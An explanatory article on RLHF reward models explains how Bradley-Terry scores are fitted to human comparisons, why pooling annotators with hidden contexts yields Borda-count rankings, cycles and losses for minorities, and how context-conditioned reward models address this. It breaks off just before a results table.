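# Context-conditional reward models versus a single scalar reward for human preferences

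## How a reward model turns human comparisons into a score

A reward model is a model trained on human judgements to give an output a numerical score. Developers of language models use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and another model, called the policy, learns to write answers that score well. Users talk to the policy.

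RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, and by 2026 it was one of several stages of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to questions, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Reward models cover qualities that no program can check, such as tone, tact and how cautious an answer should be. People disagree about these qualities, but developers usually pool everyone's judgements and fit a single scoring function to them. This has led to a dispute over whether the score should depend on the situation, the user or the standards of the setting.

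### Comparing two answers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues, describes how Anthropic collected human comparisons for an early assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. They could also mark how strongly they preferred one reply. The team discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as either-or choices of equal weight.

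OpenAI did much the same for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine answers to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36.

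People are asked to compare answers instead of writing example answers mostly because it is easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good one. The chosen answer may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the alternative. The reward model receives a long list of entries, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. An entry normally omits who made the choice and what that person thought the prompt was for.

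### From comparisons to a score

To build the reward model, engineers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number in place of the next word. Write that number as $r(x, y)$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Nobody tells the model what the right number is. It has only the choices to learn from, and a formula has to connect the two. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It takes the chance that people prefer one answer to another to be the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

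$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose someone writes, "I've had a headache since yesterday. What should I do?" A careful answer lists the warning signs and says when to see a doctor. A breezy answer suggests water, a painkiller and a nap. If the reward model gives the careful answer 2.0 and the breezy one 0.8, the difference is 1.2, and the predicted chance that a person picks the careful answer is $1/(1 + e^{-1.2})$, or about 77%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

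Training compares such predictions with what people chose. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. Here the penalty is about 0.26 if the annotator picked the careful answer and about 1.46 if they picked the breezy one. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over the whole dataset. For this pair alone, if 77 out of 100 people chose the careful answer, the average penalty is lowest when the difference between the two scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of votes, 77/23, which is again about 1.2.

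Bai and colleagues checked whether the gap between two responses' scores accurately predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the predicted percentages matched the observed ones very well. A model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident.

### Training the policy on the score

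The policy then gets a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to run freely, this goes wrong. The reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what its annotators saw, and Bai and colleagues found serious failures when they pushed the policy towards much higher scores. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The policy $\pi$ maximises

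$$\text{average of } r(x, y) \; - \; \beta \times \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that distance.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the exact solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In the headache example, if the two answers start out equally likely, the policy at $\beta = 1$ gives the careful answer 77% of the time, the same rate at which the human judges chose it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds in its favour are about 160,000 to one, so practically everyone gets the answer that 77% of the judges preferred.

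Rafailov and colleagues used the same algebra to train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Their method still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so the dispute about context applies to it too.

### What the dispute is about

Every reward model returns one number for a given answer, because training needs something to maximise, so the two approaches don't differ in how many numbers they produce. An ordinary reward model can also use context. It takes the prompt as input, so the score can change if the prompt mentions that the writer is a nurse.

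The disagreement is over context that the prompt omits, and it involves two separate questions. The first is whether the reward model should take an extra input $z$, giving $r(x, z, y)$, so that the same answer to the same prompt can score differently in different contexts. The second is whether the model should have separate parts for separate contexts, such as several reward functions combined using weights that change from case to case. A designer can do either without the other, since a single network can read a written description of the context, and a set of separate reward functions can take its weights from the prompt alone.

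The argument for giving a reward model context beyond the prompt starts from the view, taken in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), that a prompt only partly describes what the user intends. The annotator sees only the prompt and has to guess the rest. OpenAI explicitly instructed its contractors to infer what the user wanted, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these guesses might differ from what users actually intended. One can reply that users are free to say more, that capable models infer a good deal from small cues, and that where neither helps, the answer most people would like is a reasonable default. Pooling people's preferences remains standard, though according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a good deal of recent work challenges it.

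"Context" covers at least three different things here.

A preference reversal occurs when a change in context, here what the answer is for, changes which of two answers is better. Pitis and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about vitamins and the history of the dish is better for a nutrition class, while one about sales is better for a business competition.

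The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple example of differing preferences, in which one reader likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long.

A norm domain is a setting with its own standards of conduct, such as medicine, a courtroom or a friendship. The careful answer about the headache, with its list of warning signs, is proper on a clinic's website but would seem stiff and a little alarming from a friend.

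These kinds of context overlap. If a medical question comes from a doctor, that is a fact about the user, but it also means the profession's standards apply. Their differences still matter for design. A person's situation can change between two messages, while a taste for short answers tends to last. A clinic's standards apply whether or not the patient likes them, so a patient's own preferences are poor evidence of what those standards require.

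### Scores from different contexts have no common zero

Comparisons can show how far apart two answers' scores are but not the scores' absolute level, and this limitation matters more once there are several contexts. Adding 100 to both headache scores, 2.0 and 0.8, leaves the difference at 1.2 and the prediction at 77%. Further comparisons between answers to that prompt, in that context, could not show whether the right scores were 2.0 and 0.8 or 102.0 and 100.8. More generally, adding any function $c(x, z)$ to $r(x, z, y)$ changes no prediction, because $c$ cancels in the subtraction.

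Rafailov and colleagues state this formally for prompts. Two reward functions that differ only by some function of the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. Engineers have therefore mostly been able to ignore this ambiguity, because only differences in score matter when a policy chooses among answers to one prompt. Ouyang and colleagues did shift their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero, but they used one constant for the whole model, chosen for convenience, which does not establish where zero lies for each prompt.

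Adding a constant to all the scores from one context leaves their ranking unchanged, but it can change which answer is chosen when scores from several contexts are compared. Suppose the answers to a question about a headache have one set of scores from judgements about a clinic and another from judgements about friends. A designer who wants neither setting badly served picks the answer whose lower score is highest. Adding a constant to only the clinic scores can change which of an answer's two scores is lower, and therefore which answer the designer picks.

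| | Careful answer | Breezy answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Friends | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Lower of the two | 0.5 | **0.8** |
| Friends, with 5 added to both scores | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Lower of the two, after the addition | **2.0** | 0.8 |

Under the designer's rule, the breezy answer wins at first. Adding 5 to both "friends" scores makes the careful answer win, even though it changes no prediction about any human choice. The rule therefore depends on a number that the data don't determine.

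In a weighted average of contexts, the constants cancel as long as the weights are the same for every answer. They don't cancel when the rule compares levels across contexts, as the table does, when it applies one cut-off to all of them, or when the answer itself can influence which context applies. Even a weighted average doesn't account for how much a choice matters to people. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes the unit of the scores, so a difference of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to one, but that unit measures only how reliably people choose one answer over the other, so a trivial preference that everyone shares produces a bigger gap than a serious question on which people split.

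Better data could in principle set a common zero for the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't restrict comparisons to answers to the same prompt, and comparisons across prompts would put their scores on a common scale. But comparing across contexts means asking annotators rather strange questions, such as whether a careful answer at a clinic is better than a breezy answer between friends. People would no doubt choose one, but it is hard to say what their choice would mean. When the contexts are different users, this is the old problem of whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's, and comparisons made by each person separately do not settle it.

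### Why 65% agreement raised the question

Interest in context owes a lot to the finding that, in early datasets, two people who judged the same pair of answers often disagreed. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of roughly 65%, from two chatbot evaluations of 2023, where chance would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues reported a somewhat higher rate, about 73%, among the contractors who labelled their training data. Bai and colleagues found about 63%, but between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, which is a different measurement.

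A low agreement rate like this has more than one possible explanation. Suppose every pair of answers splits people 77 to 23, as the headache example did. Two people picked at random then agree with probability $0.77^2 + 0.23^2$, or about 65%. Each person might choose the careful answer 77% of the time, or 77% of people might always choose it while the other 23% always choose the breezy one. Both populations produce the same comparisons, fitted scores and agreement rate, so we can't tell them apart from the usual list of prompts, chosen answers and rejected answers. Context would explain nothing in the first population, but in the second, knowing which sort of person is asking would predict every choice.

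Some early results suggested that at least part of the disagreement had a structure. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% when they discussed them. They may have been applying different criteria and settled on one, although people also tend to give way to each other in discussion. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. The gain is modest, and about a third of the judgements still conflicted after the criteria were separated. Some of the remaining disagreement is surely inconsistency within individuals, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds to be common.

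*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. It also proves that a single reward fitted to comparisons affected by hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others.

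## What a single reward learns when contexts are mixed

Suppose an assistant repeatedly receives the same medical question, 70% of the time from laypeople and 30% of the time from clinicians, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. A plain answer is worth 1 to a layperson and 0 to a clinician. A technical answer, with doses and contraindications, is worth 0 to a layperson and 4 to a clinician. Suppose also that these values share a scale, although comparisons could never establish this, and that each person chooses between the answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own values.

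| | Share | Value of plain answer | Value of technical answer | Chance of choosing plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 70% | 1 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Clinicians | 30% | 0 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Average | | 0.7 | 1.2 | 51.7% |

The plain answer wins 51.7% of the pooled comparisons, so a single reward scores it 0.069 higher, even though the technical answer has the higher average value. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak enough (e.g. β = 0.01), the trained policy gives nearly everyone the plain answer, and the average value is 0.7.

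Giving everyone the technical answer would yield 1.2, and giving each group the answer it wants would yield 1.9. Pooling falls 1.2 short of that 1.9. Of this loss, 0.5 occurs because a comparison records which answer someone chose but very little about how much the choice mattered. The other 0.7 is lost because everyone gets the same answer, and it could be recovered only by knowing who is asking.

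Increasing the value clinicians place on the technical answer does not change which answer leads in the pooled data. Even if the technical answer were worth 4,000 to them, the laypeople's choices alone would give the plain answer 51.2% of the comparisons. The mix of annotators matters much more. The plain answer leads in the pooled data once laypeople make up about 68% of annotators, but it has the higher average value only when they make up more than 80%. Between those figures, the single reward favours the answer with the lower average value.

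### Hidden context and Borda count

The asker's profession is the hidden context in this example. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term broadly to include facts that annotators know and the reward model doesn't, differences between annotators, and instructions for some annotators to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. They also include a person's inconsistency, which they treat as an unseen variable that changes from one judgement to the next.

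In symbols, the Borda count of an answer is

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } y' \text{ of } P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x)$$

A short proof shows that a single reward ranks answers by Borda count. Suppose the fitted model predicts that an answer wins 50% of its comparisons on average, but in the data it wins 60%. Raising that answer's score would lower the training penalty, so the fit can still improve. At the best fit, every answer's predicted average win rate therefore equals its observed one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equality back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, a higher score always goes with a higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

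With two answers, Borda count is just majority vote, but adding a third can change how the first two are ranked. In the medical example, the third could be a mixed answer, a plain explanation with a technical note at the end, worth 1 to laypeople and 2 to clinicians. It wins 61.4% of its comparisons with the plain answer and 54.8% of those with the technical one. If annotators see all three pairs equally often, the average win rates are 58.1% for the mixed answer, 46.8% for the technical answer and 45.1% for the plain one. The single reward now ranks the technical answer above the plain one, even though people's preferences haven't changed and 51.7% would still pick the plain answer over the technical one. The order changed because the technical answer does better against the mixed answer than the plain one does.

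The ranking of two answers therefore depends on which other answers the developers happened to sample. This is a practical concern because language models produce many paraphrases of the same reply. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that adding near-duplicates can change the fitted scores of unrelated answers. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone has to decide what counts as close.

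Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This gives a good result in the three-answer example because the mixed answer also has the highest average value, 1.3. Critics complain that the rule rewards bland answers.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if every hidden context ranks one option above another, a single reward fitted to unlimited pooled data keeps that order. This guarantee holds only if the reward model can set each option's score freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for reward models that instead compute scores as a weighted sum of fixed features. In some populations, the fitted model ranks one answer higher even though every annotator prefers the other, because the weights that best fit the rest of the data get that pair wrong.

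### When pooling does match average value

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give conditions under which the single reward ranks answers by average value. Hidden context makes an answer's value to a randomly chosen person deviate from its average value. The conditions are that the deviations for different answers are independent and follow the same distribution, and that the difference between two of them is close to zero often enough. Annotators who misjudge every answer by a random amount, with no pattern to their mistakes, would satisfy these conditions.

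In the example of laypeople and clinicians, the remainders are neither identically distributed nor independent. The remainder is either +2.8 or −1.2 for the technical answer, and either +0.3 or −0.7 for the plain answer, so the distributions differ. The remainders also move in opposite directions, because both depend on whether the person is a layperson or a clinician. Any context that makes one answer better and the other worse will violate the independence condition.

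Pooling can fail even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average value. In their counterexample, answer A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and answer C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and 60% of people prefer it to each rival. But 90% prefer B to C, which raises B's Borda count to 0.60, above A's 0.57, so the single reward ranks B first.

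Borda count roughly replaces the value a person places on an answer with that person's ranking of it among the alternatives, so very strong preferences count for little more than fairly strong ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This slightly pleases the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money. They also concede that using average value can let the people with the most extreme preferences determine the outcome. Average value looks like the obvious target in the medical example only because we assumed there that a clinician's 4 is worth four times a layperson's 1.

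### Comparisons alone can't recover average value

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from anonymous comparisons. In the medical example, the laypeople and clinicians together choose the plain answer 51.7% of the time, although the technical answer has the higher average value. A second population in which everyone values the plain answer at 0.069 and the technical answer at zero would also choose the plain answer 51.7% of the time, but there the plain answer has the higher average value. Anonymous comparisons of the two answers look identical in both populations, so any method must rank the answers the same way in both and be wrong in one. According to Halpern and colleagues, the problem arises for any choice formula in which the chance of choosing an answer isn't proportional to the difference in value.

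Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the loss can get. They give every user a separate Bradley-Terry model, as the medical example does, with values between 0 and 1 and a number $s$ for how sharply choices respond to value. They then divide the best achievable average value by the average value a method delivers. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

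$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible answers. The proof uses a population much like the laypeople and clinicians, in which a small minority cares a great deal about one answer and the majority mildly prefers all the others.

Dividing the medical values by 4 puts that example on their scale, with $s = 4$. No method can then guarantee a factor below about 2.1, and Borda count guarantees at most 4.3. The actual factor in the example is 1.2/0.7, or about 1.7. When RLHF penalizes drift from the starting model, its worst-case factor becomes exponential in $s$. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives, because the reward then fits poorly on the answers the policy has to choose between.

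These ratios need a meaningful zero, which comparisons don't determine. Adding 10 to every value in the medical example lowers the ratio from 1.7 to 1.05 without changing any choice. The difference in average value stays at 0.5, so it is the safer number to quote.

Richer data would help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator can, under mild conditions, identify the whole distribution of preferences, while one comparison each cannot. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that anonymous either-or choices can't separate people with stable, opposed preferences from people who had no real preference and chose only because the form required it. A better estimator doesn't fix this. As alternatives, the paper considers asking the same annotator again and allowing people to abstain.

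A reward model that takes into account who made each choice can still explain their disagreement incorrectly. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares one reward and that annotators differ in how reliably they follow it. Their model multiplies each difference in reward by a number that depends on the annotator's characteristics. It could fit the medical example perfectly by giving laypeople a multiplier of 1 and clinicians a multiplier of −4. But Liu and colleagues interpret a negative multiplier as a sign of a non-expert or even adversarial annotator, so the clinicians would be wrongly classified as lacking expertise or acting adversarially. The mistake would show up on questions where both groups agree, such as whether a correct dose is better than a wrong one.

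### Predicting a range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, distributional preference learning. The reward model predicts a distribution of values for each answer, which should be wide where hidden context matters and narrow where it doesn't. In one version the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

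$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values.

They tested both on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The original data had little hidden context. The harmlessness prompts were mostly designed to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which standard the annotators had applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 judged by the original standard, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time. The experiment shows what happens when prompts give no clue to the standard, unlike the prompts in Anthropic's original data.

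To detect hidden context, they computed a statistic called $r^2$, the share of the variation in value that the prompt and answer explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the predicted means}}{\text{variance of the predicted means} + \text{average predicted variance}}$$

For the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on harmlessness data alone and 0.53 on the two combined. For the ten-value version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the data lowered $r^2$ in both versions. The absolute values are less informative, because the two versions give very different values for the same data and a low value can come from careless annotators as well as from a real difference in standards.

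The second test used 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful reply. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher, and also measured its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. In the "cautious" rows, an answer's score is the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution instead of the mean.

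| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

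Predicting a distribution didn't help until the researchers also switched to cautious scoring. Before that, both versions preferred the harmful reply more often than the standard model did. In the best result, the model preferred the harmful reply in 13.4% of pairs, or about 25, compared with 47 for the standard model trained on both kinds of data. That is a real improvement with a small loss of accuracy, but a model that applied the harmlessness standard to these prompts could have done as well as the harmlessness-only model, which made 7 such mistakes.

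Caution works in this case because a harmful reply is very bad by one standard, while a safe refusal is only unhelpful by the other. It would not help with the medical question, where each answer is worth zero to a sizeable group, so both distributions have the same low end. The formula also draws the values of the two answers independently, but in the medical example a person's profession determines both. The method can therefore detect that people disagree about an answer, but it can't identify which people prefer which answer.

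### Two lower bounds, two yardsticks

Two later papers prove that a single reward must fall short when groups differ, but each paper compares it with something different.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, compare it with a policy trained for one group alone. They take the policy that the single reward produces, score it by a group's own reward minus the usual drift penalty, and subtract the result from the score of that group's ideal policy. For a group that supplies a share $\eta$ of the data, they state that

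$$\text{gap} \geq \frac{\lambda}{64\beta^2 L} \cdot \frac{\epsilon(1-\eta)}{D^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups it is the distance between their choice probabilities. The constants $\lambda$, $L$ and $D$ depend on the features the model uses and on the policy. The bound grows as a group becomes smaller or more unusual. (The proof sketch squares the mismatch between rewards and the stated bound does not, so the direction of the result is safer than its exact form.)

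In the medical example, with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that gives each answer half the time, the gap is 1.39 for clinicians and 0.10 for laypeople. Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result, which is right if the aim is to give every group its ideal policy. No policy that treats all askers alike could do that. Even one trained on the true average values would leave gaps of 0.87 for clinicians and 0.27 for laypeople. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the single reward produces a bad compromise.

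Their experiments indicate how lopsided the compromise can be. They had GPT-4 imitate two groups of users with different tastes and trained a single reward model on the mixture. With equal numbers in each group, the model predicted the two groups' choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Simulated users with assigned tastes are probably more sharply divided than real ones. They then trained separate reward models for the groups.

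Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, which also proposes a mixture of reward models, compare the single reward's predictions with those of a model that knows which group each annotator belongs to. Their bound applies to the average training penalty:

$$\text{penalty} \geq 2\rho K \cdot \text{average over prompts of } \text{Var}(\bar{p}_1, \ldots, \bar{p}_K) + H$$

Each of the $K$ groups makes up at least a share $\rho$ of annotators for every prompt, and $\bar{p}_k$ is group $k$'s average chance of choosing the first answer. The last term, $H$, is the penalty that would remain if the model were given the group and predicted its choices perfectly.

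For the medical question, the single reward's penalty is 0.693, almost exactly that of a coin toss. A model that knew the asker's profession would have a penalty of 0.435. The difference is 0.258, and the bound guarantees a difference of at least 0.153. The bound can miss a real loss because it averages each group's choices over pairs of answers before comparing the groups, so disagreements in opposite directions can cancel.

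Shen and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is true as long as the group stays hidden. The single reward lacks only information about who is asking, and it still fits its data well. It predicts that 51.7% of people will choose the plain answer, and 51.7% do. With one pair of answers per prompt, a model that can set each score freely can match any pooled percentage except 0 or 100, so no test that compares its predictions with pooled choices will find anything wrong.

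### Three answers and a cycle

With three or more answers per prompt, a single reward may be unable to fit the pooled choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for a fit. It must be possible to assign each answer a positive number so that the odds of choosing one answer over another equal the ratio of their numbers. Equivalently, the log-odds must add up. If the log-odds of choosing A over B are 0.3 and those of choosing B over C are 0.2, then those of choosing A over C must be 0.5.

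The plain, technical and mixed answers fail this test. The plain answer trails the mixed one by 0.465, and the mixed one leads the technical one by 0.191, so the plain answer should trail the technical one by 0.274, but it leads by 0.069. When annotators see each pair equally often, the best single reward predicts that about 49% of people prefer plain to technical, when 51.7% do. Pukdee and colleagues show that when no perfect fit exists, training finds the closest one, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data, so rarely compared pairs influence the result less.

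That misfit is small, and some other set of scores would at least rank every pair the way the majority does. No set of scores can do that when the majority's preferences form a cycle. Suppose the medical question now comes equally often from laypeople, clinicians with time to read and clinicians in a hurry, and that the third possible answer is a single line.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
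|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Plain | One line | Technical |
| Clinicians with time | Technical | Plain | One line |
| Clinicians in a hurry | One line | Technical | Plain |

Each group has a consistent order of preference, but the majority preferences form what voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Two thirds of people prefer the plain answer to the single line, two thirds prefer the single line to the technical answer, and two thirds prefer the technical answer to the plain one. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with the same proportions, using three people who each have a consistent ranking.

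Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show by addition why no single reward can fit such choices. The three differences in score around the loop must sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. For odds of two to one, each difference must be log 2, and three of those sum to about 2.08. By symmetry, the best single reward scores all three answers equally and predicts 50% for every pair, when the true figure is 67%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that cycles are the only obstacle to a reward that ranks every pair as the majority does. Matching the percentages as well requires the stricter condition that Pukdee and colleagues describe.

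Dong and colleagues measure their loss against the pooled percentages, so it would be zero for the original pair of medical answers, however poorly the result served the clinicians. They argue that more detailed internal representations make cycles a bigger problem, since a model that represents two answers identically can't represent a conflict between them. On several preference datasets, they often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail. But a more detailed representation can in principle reproduce any scores that a coarser one allows, so training and limited data probably contribute to the higher error at high levels of detail.

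*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* avoids the problem of cycles by doing without scores. It trains a policy directly on a model of pairwise preferences, looking for one that no other policy beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible guarantee on average value in their setting. For the cycle above, the policy would give each of the three answers a third of the time. That is fair in a way, but each reader would get their first choice only a third of the time. If the reward model took the reader's group as an input, there would be no cycle, and every reader could get their first choice every time.

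## Stating the context in words

The most direct way to give a reward model the context is to describe it in words. Engineers build most reward models from language models, so a sentence about the context can go into the input before the conversation. It might describe the user, the scenario behind the request or a criterion that the answer should meet. The context might also be a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company writes for its assistant. The score becomes $r(x, z, y)$, and training can use the Bradley-Terry formula as before. One network processes the whole input, so this design needs no router, the component that sets the weights when there are several reward functions.

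Pitis and colleagues split the evaluation of answers into two steps. First, a person states the context or a model infers it, and then the answers are judged within that context. For the medical question, the first step is to determine whether a layperson or a clinician is asking, and the second is to decide whether the plain or the technical answer serves that person better. An ordinary reward model does both steps at once, so nobody can see which context it used.

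They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. They argue that perhaps most comparisons between answers are not basic. For example, the better answer to a question about etiquette may depend on where the user lives.

### Misjudging within a context, or guessing the wrong one

Either step can introduce error, and Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that shows how much each contributes. Let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability of context $z$ given prompt $x$, and let $\Delta_z$ be the true difference in value between two answers in that context. Given only the prompt, the difference is the average over contexts, $\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \Delta_z$. This definition takes average value as the target, but a single reward fitted to pooled choices does not generally recover that average.

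The model has its own estimates of both parts, written with hats, so its overall estimate is $\hat\Delta = \sum_z \hat p(z \mid x)\, \hat\Delta_z$. To compare the two, add and subtract $\sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \hat\Delta_z$, group the terms, and use the fact that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes:

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)|$$

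The first sum measures misjudgement within contexts, and the second measures wrong guesses about which context applies. The example below returns to the medical question, using invented estimates.

| | Laypeople | Clinicians | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 70% | 30% | |
| True value of plain minus technical | +1 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Estimated share | 80% | 20% | |
| Estimated value of plain minus technical | +1.2 | −3 | +0.36 |

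The total error is 0.86. Misjudgement within contexts accounts for 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.44, and the wrong shares account for 1.2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1, or 0.42. The bound is exact in this case. The model picks the plain answer even though the technical one has the higher average value. With the right shares but the same wrong values, it would have narrowly picked the technical answer (−0.06), and with the right values but the wrong shares, it would have scored the two answers equally.

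If the asker is definitely a clinician and the model treats them as a layperson, the error is much larger. The true difference is −4. The model would have predicted −3 given the correct context, but it predicts +1.2. Of the 5.2 error, 1 comes from the model's estimate of clinicians' preferences and 4.2 from the wrong guess about the asker.

The bound holds for any way of dividing prompts into contexts, so it can't show that a particular division makes the problem easier. With no contexts, all the error is misjudgement. At the other extreme, a context could read "the preferred response is the technical one". Judging would then be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. They suggest that if models judge accurately once they have the context, annotators' time may be better spent describing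 contexts than ranking answers to ambiguous prompts.

### A dataset built from preference reversals

Testing whether models judge accurately within a context was hard in 2024. The main dataset with written criteria was Preference Bench, and a reward model called UltraRM scored 88.8% on it without the criteria. Including them added only about two points. Pitis and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which every pair of answers comes with two contexts that favour opposite answers, so a model that ignores the context can do no better than chance.

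The dataset started with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two answers and two criteria that each favoured a different answer. The instructions ruled out direct opposites such as "concise" and "detailed". GPT-4 Turbo then checked every proposal against five requirements, including that reasonable people might adopt either criterion and that both answers were high quality. For each surviving criterion, it wrote a scenario of up to 100 words that implied the criterion without stating it, and a final check removed the failures. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing.

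The essay on pineapple pizza comes from this dataset. The criterion behind the nutrition class asks for verified nutritional facts and historical data, and the one behind the business competition asks about the economic impact on the food industry. (The prompt asks for five paragraphs. As printed, both answers have one.)

Pitis and colleagues checked 100 items of each kind without seeing the labels. They agreed with the dataset 97% of the time when they had the criterion and 95% when they had the scenario. Agreement is high for preference data because the task is easy. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each answer to satisfy its criterion, and the business answer even includes the words "an economic perspective". They accepted an easier task in exchange for fewer ambiguous items.

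### How much a stated context helps

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each model picked the right answer. The last column comes from Multifaceted Bench, another team's synthetic dataset, in which the context is a system prompt.

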